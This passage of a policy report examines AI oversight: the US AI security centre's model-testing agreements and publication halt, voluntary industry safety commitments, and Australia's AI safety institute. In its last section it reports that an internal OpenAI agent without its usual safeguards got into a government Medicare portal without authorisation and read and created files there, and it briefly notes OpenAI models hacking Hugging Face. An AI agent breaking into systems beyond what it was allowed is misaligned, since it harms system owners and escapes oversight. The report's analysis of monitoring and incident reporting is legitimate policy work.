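Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre in the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, praised it as the right place in government to bring companies together "on a voluntary basis", as quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. Companies may want a stronger centre because they value good tests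 or because they prefer voluntary testing to regulation, so their support is poor evidence about whether the centre is independent of them.

### What the agreements cover

The centre announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). MeriTalk reports that the centre later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

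Under the agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre can evaluate models before release, assess them again afterwards and do related research. Developers frequently hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what the models could do without them. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

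By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models. That is a lot for $10 million a year, though one model can go through several evaluations.

The public learns little about the test results. The Congressional Research Service points out that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing and left out some frontier developers. NIST's announcement in May gave the number of evaluations but did not name the unreleased models or describe what testers found in them. ABC News contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards.

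The agreements also do little to make developers act on a bad result. NIST expects them to lead to "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides what to repair and whether to delay a launch. The centre can warn other agencies, some of which have real powers, as Anthropic's suspension of access in June showed. But that suspension is weak evidence that the centre's findings have consequences, because the Congressional Research Service mentions it without connecting it to any test by the centre.

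### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second route for testing models before release and put other agencies in charge of it. The order, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) 60 days to set up the scheme. They had to consult several White House officials and the commerce secretary, who would act through the director of NIST. The order doesn't mention the testing centre. Commerce was a late addition to the list of those consulted, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's comparison of the order with a draft from May.

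The scheme has five steps.

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development meets that threshold.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
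5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before a limited release to partners, and the public launch may come later. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14.

The order states that this part of it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. A developer that stays out faces no penalty, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a law firm's guide for clients, that it may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming a trusted partner. This puts some pressure on developers to join, especially those that sell to the government. The Congressional Research Service sees possible gaps if major developers decline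 to take part or officials define covered models too narrowly, and doubts whether 30 days will always be long enough to find the risks. It also notes that the order relies on existing appropriations.

Another gap is that the benchmark measures hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking might never qualify as a covered frontier model. The centre's own evaluations also cover biology and chemistry, so the new scheme is a poor substitute for them.

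### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete, but would not disclose its contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Staff went through the framework with companies the next day. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that only a select group of companies would know the details.

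Most of what the public knows about it comes from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They described a framework for closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but neither was clearly defined. The government would keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log their access. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review. The government encouraged companies to send versions as close as possible to the public release, which is sensible because an early version can behave quite differently from the released one. It was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. In September, the White House asked two developers to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them.

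The framework excludes open models, which is hard to justify on safety grounds alone. Because the release of an open model cannot be reversed, testing beforehand is more valuable for open models than for closed ones of equal ability. The best argument for the exclusion is that open models are usually less capable. For example, the AI Security Institute reports that American and British testers found the Chinese open model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models in hacking. But this argument holds only while open models lag behind, and a capability threshold would exclude the weaker ones anyway.

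There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret, since developers could train for a published hacking test and foreign governments could learn from it what American agencies look for. Those reasons apply much less to the framework, which sets out who may take part and how the government will protect their models. The order didn't classify the framework, but a White House official told Axios that the government didn't have to publish it just because it was unclassified. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration struck an agreement in September with Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, but declined around the end of October to give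 it key documents about the framework.

The secrecy makes it very hard to judge whether the scheme works. Outsiders cannot tell how many companies refused to take part or whether any release changed after a review. A company that was not invited to the August meeting may not know whether the government wants to see its model.

### The instruction to stop publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, described the instruction as covering public reports on the capabilities of leading models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's report. Some officials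 believed the order gave a new group work that the centre already did.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected within weeks. In his *CAISI Letter* (2026) to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, he asked them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He supported a role for the NSA but wanted it to work with the centre. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's published work on security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

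The halt was only partial, although ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The centre's web page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released on 16 June, a week after the news of the halt. The Kimi K3 assessment also seems to date from the summer. By early December the centre had issued practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. NIST was also inviting comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task. The restriction therefore seems likely to apply mainly to results about the leading American models, leaving the centre able to publish on Chinese models and on methods.

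If so, the centre has kept publishing the reports least likely to change what American companies do. A critical report on DeepSeek may steer customers away from DeepSeek, but it puts no pressure on OpenAI or Google. Publicity was also the only sanction the centre could apply by itself. Without it, a developer that ignores a bad result need only worry about what other officials may do with the finding.

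Security is a serious reason to withhold some results, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. But the British institute's report on Mythos shows that a tester can publish useful findings about a dangerous model. Officials could remove the sensitive passages from the American centre's reports and let it publish the rest.

### Who runs the centre

The centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, took the job and was reportedly pushed out after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

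Control had begun to move to the White House by then. Reuters, citing The Information, reported on 12 October that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the centre jointly. If the timing is right, Cairncross was already helping to run the centre when it was told to stop publishing. The same report described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. In November two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

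Critics told the Associated Press that political officials might change or soften findings to please the industry. They have reason to worry, because the administration wants American AI to advance quickly and in September asked the leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact. A harsh report on one of their models would therefore embarrass the White House as well as the company. But there is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, and the centre was never fully independent of politicians, since it has always belonged to a department whose secretary the president appoints. Commerce did, however, keep the testers somewhat separate from the people promoting the president's AI policy.

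Defenders of the arrangement expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps funding. Their argument that it will also gain influence deserves more weight than critics usually give it. The Ada Lovelace Institute complained that the expertise in Britain's institute is cut off from anyone who can act on its findings. An American tester who works beside the national cyber director, by contrast, can warn him the same day, and the White House has already shown that it can get a model taken offline. Reuters reports that the centre has a role in the new framework, although the order gives the main decisions to other agencies.

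The hope of more money has less behind it so far. The centre's allocation was still $10 million a year in November.

Both sides may well be right, because moving closer to the White House can make it easier both to act on a finding and to suppress it. The halt in publication makes suppression much harder to rule out. Outsiders now mostly have to rely on the administration's account, but if the centre could publish, they could compare its results with what the administration did about them.

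### The bill to put the centre into law

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bipartisan bill, sponsored by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, to establish the centre in law. The bill would give the centre a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Authorisation doesn't provide the money, so the centre would still depend on Congress to appropriate it later.

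Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities. He proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported more than $20 million and promised to work on the number. Even $20 million would be about a quarter of the British institute's budget, while $100 million would exceed it. Obernolte also proposed removing a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, but withdrew that proposal.

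The bill's clearest benefit would be to make the institute permanent. Axios traces the institute to an executive order that Biden issued in 2023, and Trump rescinded Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office. The institute survived because the Commerce Department chose to keep it. If it were established by statute, a future secretary could not simply close it. Stable funding would also help it recruit, since few experts want to join an office that might not exist in a year.

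The bill would do much less about the centre's lack of power. Roll Call's description mentions no power to demand a model, delay a release or penalise a company that ignores a finding. Developers' cooperation would remain voluntary. Another bill approved the same day would have NIST track flaws in AI systems, also through a voluntary programme.

Legal status alone would not restore the centre's independence either. Its officials could remain in the Commerce Department on paper while taking instructions from the White House, roughly as they reportedly do now. To prevent that, Congress would have to add protections that Roll Call's account does not mention, such as a fixed term for the director and a requirement to publish results with only sensitive details removed.

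## Whether companies keep voluntary safety promises

The British and American institutes both depend on developers to do things that no law requires. Developers have made many such promises since 2023, and there is now enough of a record to see which ones last. Most leading companies have published the documents they promised, and several have let governments test their models. There is much less public evidence that companies keep promises that require money or time, and two leading developers have since loosened rules that could have made them wait while a rival went ahead.

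### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments on AI to the Biden White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. Trump later rescinded Biden's main AI order, but the commitments stayed in place.

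The White House set up no way to check whether companies were keeping their voluntary commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and scored all 16 companies on each one. A company earned a point only if material it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses didn't count. Two of the researchers scored every item separately, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

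The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta each got 66.7%, and no other company scored above IBM's 53.3%. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13.3%. The scores reflect what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, and some are now out of date.

The averages for the eight commitments vary much more than the overall figure suggests.

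| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images so that people can identify them | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Attack models to find their flaws (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
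| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The best result is inflated because companies that made no audio or images passed automatically. The eight that did make them averaged about 84%.

The companies scored worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The paper gives two averages for this category because it counts Palantir as 0% in one place and 100% in another, though the overall average rounds to 53% either way. At least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. Some of those zeros are unfair, since a company that mostly uses other people's models has few weights to protect, and a company that develops its own has good reason not to disclose its defences. But at least one company had publicly documented each of the three security measures, so the others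 could probably have disclosed something without making theft easier.

Some individual indicators are more informative than the averages. Every company had published what its models could do, which also advertises them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because of their testing agreements with the American institute. They were also the only companies to show that they had red-teamed for every kind of risk the White House had listed. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

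### What the scores can't tell us

A score of zero means the researchers found no adequate documentation. It doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Scores can also be too high, because a published policy earns the point whether or not staff follow it. Wang and colleagues also credited companies for helpful steps even when their other conduct undermined those steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although it uses end-to-end encryption, which hides child sexual exploitation from anyone trying to detect it.

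Vague promises made the scoring harder. It isn't obvious, for example, how much a company must do to have "advanced privacy". The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of the items, but two people guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time. The vagueness also let companies judge their own compliance generously. Salesforce claimed credit for a programme that rewards people who find security flaws, but didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

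The study can't show that the promises changed the companies' behaviour. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. The first seven signatories also scored much higher than the eight that joined in September 2023. The researchers suspect that the early signers' ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some of the high scores reflect things the companies would have done anyway.

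Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed testing agreements with the US centre in May 2026, so by the study's reasoning they would now earn the point for sharing information with government, bringing the total to four of the 16 companies. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a September 2026 New York Times report that staff concerns about the cybersecurity of OpenAI's models had gone unheeded months before those models hacked into Hugging Face. The report doesn't contradict OpenAI's 2024 score, which was the highest of any company, but it suggests that a company's published policies may reveal little about what happens inside it.

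### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul. Nine of them had already made promises to the White House. The other seven were xAI, the French company Mistral, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and China's Zhipu.

The central promise was more precise than anything in the White House list. Each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The framework would define the level of risk the company considered intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below that level. If no safeguard could do that for a model, the company would not develop or deploy it.

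At least ten of the signatories published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The Seoul summit didn't prompt all of these, since Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023 and Google published its own a few days before the summit. But most of the others appeared in February 2025, the month of the deadline, which is fairly good evidence that a promise to publish a specific document by a specific date can get companies to act. Publication doesn't show that the documents are good, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that they contained few internal checks that could resist commercial pressure.

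A company can also rewrite its framework whenever it likes. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to let it relax safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections. It promised to first make sure that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to announce any such change. In February 2026 Anthropic removed a 2023 promise not to train more capable models until it had adequate safeguards. The company argued that stopping would do little good if less careful developers carried on.

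In both of these revisions, a leading developer made its own caution depend partly on what its competitors do. That matters more than the fact that the frameworks changed. Revising a framework isn't in itself a sign of bad faith, since companies writing policies in 2023 could hardly anticipate the models of 2026.

### Why it is hard to be careful alone

An example shows why a developer might do that even if it sincerely wants everyone to be careful. Suppose firms A and B are each about to release a model, and each must decide whether to test it thoroughly or cut corners. The numbers below are invented and represent each firm's profit minus its expected losses from accidents.

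| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 4, B gets 12 |
| **A cuts corners** | A gets 12, B gets 4 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

Both firms would rather both be careful and get 10 each than both cut corners and get 6 each. But if B is careful, A gets 12 by cutting corners and only 10 by being careful. If B cuts corners, A gets 6 by doing the same and only 4 by being careful. A therefore gains 2 by cutting corners whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both cut corners and get 6 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the two firms promise each other to be careful and nobody checks, the payoffs stay the same, and each still gains by breaking its promise.

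A penalty of 3 for cutting corners makes being careful the better choice whatever the other firm does. If the other firm is careful, a firm that cuts corners now gets 9, less than the 10 it would get by being careful. If the other firm cuts corners, it gets 3 by doing the same, less than the 4 it would get by being careful. But the firms must expect to pay the penalty. If the authorities catch only one offender in four, the penalty has to be more than 8 to outweigh the gain of 2 from cutting corners.

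The firms could also cooperate without a penalty if each could verify what the other was doing. Suppose each promises to be careful for as long as the other is, and an inspector they both trust examines their work before release. If the inspector catches A cutting corners, B cuts corners too, and A gets 6. If the inspector misses it, A gets 12. When the inspector catches one cheat in three, cheating yields 10 on average, the same as honesty, and with any better inspector honesty yields more. This solution is more fragile than a penalty because it depends on trust. A firm that expects its rival to cheat regardless still does better by cheating too, so two suspicious firms can each keep getting 6. A third developer that never joined the agreement would cause the same problem.

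The example leaves out the customers and staff a careless developer might lose, and the lawsuits it might face. If those losses came to more than 2, the dilemma would disappear. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in September 2026 that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety", as Duball reports. He is probably right about some safety measures, since customers want models that follow instructions and don't delete their files. The dilemma applies to measures that delay a launch or weaken a product, and that mainly protect people other than the customer. OpenAI's and Anthropic's explanations for their revisions suggest that developers themselves think they face a problem of this kind with such measures.

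### The pact of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. According to its title, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, drafted the accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who told Semafor that he began thinking about the pact at a state dinner the week before. If these reports are accurate, Meta wrote the terms that all six companies accepted.

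Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the pact at length. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models during training and use, looking for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
2. It gives an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
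3. It brings in an independent external auditor or evaluator to make its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of its board oversees all this and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

Trump called the pact "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* reports that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. In that respect the pact is weaker than the 2023 commitments, which included public reports on what models could and could not do.

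The pact originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the administration's AI task force met the six companies and agreed some (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By the end of December 2026, each company should have formed its internal team, hired an outside auditor and announced a timetable for its technical controls. By the end of January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards in place for those controls. The wording on the boards is softer, as each company "will aim to" have its independent committee meet by the same date, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Auditors have no deadline for finishing an audit.

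None of these deadlines has passed yet, so it's too early to say whether any company has kept or broken the pact. The dates make the pact better than it was in September. After Seoul, a deadline seems to have helped persuade several companies to publish frameworks, and hiring an auditor by December 31 is an equally definite task.

The audits are a weaker check than they might seem. In the example of the two firms, the inspector helps because each firm learns what the other has done. Under the pact, the auditor reports to a committee of the audited company's own board. A company that has tested its model thoroughly doesn't learn whether its rivals did the same, so it has as much reason as before to fear falling behind. The public doesn't hear about carelessness either, so it can't punish it. An auditor may also hesitate to upset the company that chose it and may hire it again. Desai (2026),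 in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, which is a fair question, though Desai has a commercial interest in the answer because he runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments.

Opinions of the pact differ mostly over whether self-regulation can work at all. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that other questions remain unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR (quoted in Duball) that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" between developers can reduce the harms of AI. The payoff example supports Pascal's view that the race matters, but it also shows that rivals could in principle restrain each other without a law. For that, the pact would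 need to let them see each other's results, or let someone they all trust see them.

Companies are still making new promises. In December 2026 several developers, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, agreed to ten Dumfries House Principles, which the Ditchley Foundation drafted after King Charles III hosted a meeting in Scotland. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes their aim as "a human-centred approach" to developing and applying AI. Anyone scoring companies on that aim in two years will have trouble deciding what counts as meeting it, as researchers did with the promise to advance privacy.

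### Promises as a rehearsal for law

Defenders of voluntary promises can fairly argue that when companies made their first commitments in 2023, hardly anyone knew what a sensible rule for frontier models would look like, and the promises let developers and governments experiment. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute test their models in 2024, when no law required it. Companies also wrote safety frameworks, and California's law on frontier models and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI later called for similar documents from the largest developers. Wang and colleagues, who are critical of the companies, accept that voluntary measures let firms experiment and consider more than their legal exposure.

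The frameworks came before the legal duties, which fits this account well, and the two are too similar to be a coincidence. Legislators could also see from real frameworks which parts were vague or missing.

It is harder to show that the promises made the companies any safer in the meantime. Anthropic and OpenAI had their frameworks before Seoul, and the companies that signed in 2023 knew that governments were considering regulation. They may have acted because they had promised to, because they expected a law, or because they thought it was good practice. There is no comparable group of developers that made no promises, so nobody can separate these causes. Wang and colleagues observe that there is little evidence yet on how voluntary and mandatory AI policies compare.

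*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* compares six ways of governing AI and describes developers' voluntary commitments as the weakest institutional design of the six. It includes them because in practice they govern the most capable models. The ratings are one author's judgment, but the description fits a system in which Anthropic could drop its promise to hold back training just by publishing a new version of its policy.

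So the reply is a reasonable argument for using promises as first drafts of legislation, but a poor one for using them to replace it. The September pact could still become such a draft, because it includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. For now, that looks unlikely at the federal level because Trump still opposes federal legislation, Duball reports, and Congress is at an impasse.

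## Australia: an institute set up as mandatory rules were dropped

On 25 November 2025 the Australian government announced an AI safety institute, and a week later it shelved its plans for ten mandatory rules on high-risk AI. An OpenAI agent later broke into a government health portal, and nobody in the government knew for almost three months. After the break-in, and within a year of shelving the rules, the government changed course and promised a regulator that could penalise developers.

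### The ten guardrails

The shelved rules came from *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, a proposals paper that the government published in September 2024, when Ed Husic was industry minister. The paper called them guardrails. They would have bound both the developers of AI and the organisations that use it in high-risk settings, and the government also proposed to cover the most capable general-purpose models, because nobody can foresee all their uses. Those covered would have had to:

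1. publish an account of who is responsible for AI in the organisation and how it will comply;
2. run a process for finding and reducing risks;
3. protect their systems and manage the quality and origin of their data;
4. test models before use and monitor them afterwards;
5. make sure that people can control the system or step in;
6. tell people when AI is making a decision about them, when they are dealing with AI and when AI has made the content they see;
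7. give those affected a way to challenge the outcome;
8. share information about data, models and systems with other firms in the supply chain;
9. keep records that let outsiders check compliance;
10. go through an assessment that certifies compliance.

None of the ten was a duty to tell the government when something had gone wrong.

### An institute inside a department

The institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources and was set up in a hurry. The establishment plan, which the department later released under freedom of information law (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), starts on 24 November, the day before the public announcement. The tasks for the first week include appointing a project board and writing the plan itself. In a submission to ministers, *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), the department asked them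 to note its approach by 8 December.

The government committed about A$30 million to the institute, roughly a quarter of what its British counterpart spends in a year. *Keep Australians safe*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' safety chapter of the National AI Plan, gives the institute the job of monitoring and testing AI and sharing what it learns with ministers and regulators. The institute is also meant to publish research and work with institutes abroad. Information Age's *Australia to establish AI Safety Institute* quotes Tim Ayres, who had succeeded Husic as minister, calling the institute "the government's hub of AI safety expertise".

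The plan left existing regulators to ensure that AI companies complied with local law. The institute could only advise them and point out where legislation needed updating. Parliament had passed no law giving it powers, so it could not demand to see a model or penalise a company that refused. Some early coverage suggested a stronger body, and Startup Daily reported that the institute would ensure compliance.

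### Why the government relied on existing law

Ministers released the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) on 2 December. In *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, the law firm MinterEllison told clients that there would be no standalone AI Act and that the guardrails would not become mandatory. It interpreted this light regulation as an attempt to speed up investment. Johnson (2025) wrote in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* that the government had given business what it wanted.

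The government reasoned that most Australian law is technology-neutral. A bank that discriminates against a borrower breaks the same law whether a clerk or a program made the decision, and the regulator that already knows banking is well placed to deal with it. Another law firm, Maddocks, pointed out that the plan still allowed targeted reforms where new risks emerged. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had recommended that ministers pause the guardrails until they had reviewed existing law for gaps.

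There is decent evidence for this view as it applies to users of AI. A government review of health care, the Therapeutic Goods Administration's *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), found that the health department's own legislation was likely to need only minor and technical changes, though it added that the guardrails might help where there were gaps. In April 2026 the prudential regulator, which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, threatened to act against firms with poor controls on AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Australia Regulator Threatens Enforcement for Poor AI Controls* (2026), and it needed no new statute to do so. But no Australian regulator had comparable power over the companies that build the most capable models.

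### The charge of symbolism

The institute itself had broad support, including from Microsoft, trade unions and academics, as Dudley-Nicholson (2025) reported in *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards*, and from the Business Council of Australia. The campaign group Australians for AI Safety, represented by Greg Sadler, called it a "great start" in its statement *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), but warned that its success would depend on its leadership and on keeping to its mission.

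The criticism came a week later, when it turned out that the institute would have no new rules to support. In *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, the legal scholars Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called the decision on guardrails a major reversal. Malcolm Thatcher, a specialist in digital risk, told IDM for *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* that the government had "dropped the ball" on a framework for AI. The same article criticised the plan for giving organisations no specific guidance on how privacy, discrimination and consumer law apply to the AI they use. This criticism is as much about education as about law, because firms can hardly follow an existing rule if nobody has explained how it applies to AI.

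Commentary was harsher by March 2026, when Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), in *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, described the plan as little more than a single dot point. By then the government had also scrapped a proposed advisory body of AI experts, and the AI researcher Toby Walsh had warned that without guardrails, young people risked being sacrificed for technology companies' profits.

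Taken together, the objections are that the institute would be symbolic without binding rules, incentives and education. In early 2026 this was still a prediction, since the institute was only a few months old and nobody could fairly have expected it to have changed much.

### The Medicare breach

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the government's Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that Services Australia runs for the public health insurance scheme. The agent got the server to carry out its instructions without a password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that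 it had reached patient records or other personal information.

The dates below come from documents tabled in the Australian parliament and published in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
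| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Its staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office find out | 92 |

OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 am to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. The company has since apologised. It acknowledged in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have handled its response better. It later told a parliamentary inquiry that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

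### Which duty would have brought earlier notice

The delay had separate causes, and a single rule would not have cured all of them.

For up to 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. It found the breach only by reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. A duty to report incidents has no effect until the company knows about them, so only better monitoring could have shortened this part of the delay. The fourth guardrail might have helped if it had covered models still inside the lab, but that coverage is doubtful because the proposal was mainly about AI in use.

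OpenAI then took at least 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. If the law had required developers to report a serious incident involving one of their agents within 72 hours of discovering it, the government would have heard by 15 August at the latest, 26 days before the email arrived. Several American states have similar reporting duties. Australia had none, and the abandoned guardrails would not have created one.

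Existing Australian law does not seem to have filled the gap. Under the Privacy Act, an organisation must report a breach of personal information it holds if serious harm is likely. That duty would have fallen on Services Australia, which didn't know about the breach, and according to OpenAI the agent had not reached any personal information. The law on critical infrastructure also requires operators to report attacks on their own systems. Both laws suit cases where the victim finds out first and the intruder keeps quiet, but here the owner of the intruding software knew for a month while the victim did not. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes a proposal to strengthen the agency's position, but that proposal also concerned outside organisations that had themselves suffered a breach.

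The government was at fault for the last nine days. Services Australia treated the email as an ordinary report of a software flaw, and the institute that was supposed to be the hub of expertise on AI found out at about the same time as the prime minister's office. The official inquiry, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, concluded that officials had designed their procedures for malicious attacks and had not recognised early enough that this incident was different. A reporting duty therefore has to specify a recipient with staff who can understand the report. In this case it would have made sense to send a copy of the email to the institute, which could have read it without any statutory power.

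Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide for themselves how, when and what to report after incidents like this. OpenAI did eventually report the breach, apparently without any legal obligation to do so. A badly written duty could discourage such candour, for example if it penalised companies that found a breach in their old logs for not finding it sooner. Setting the reporting deadline from the date of discovery would avoid that problem, but companies would then have less reason to search, so the law would also need to require monitoring.

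### The rules planned for 2027

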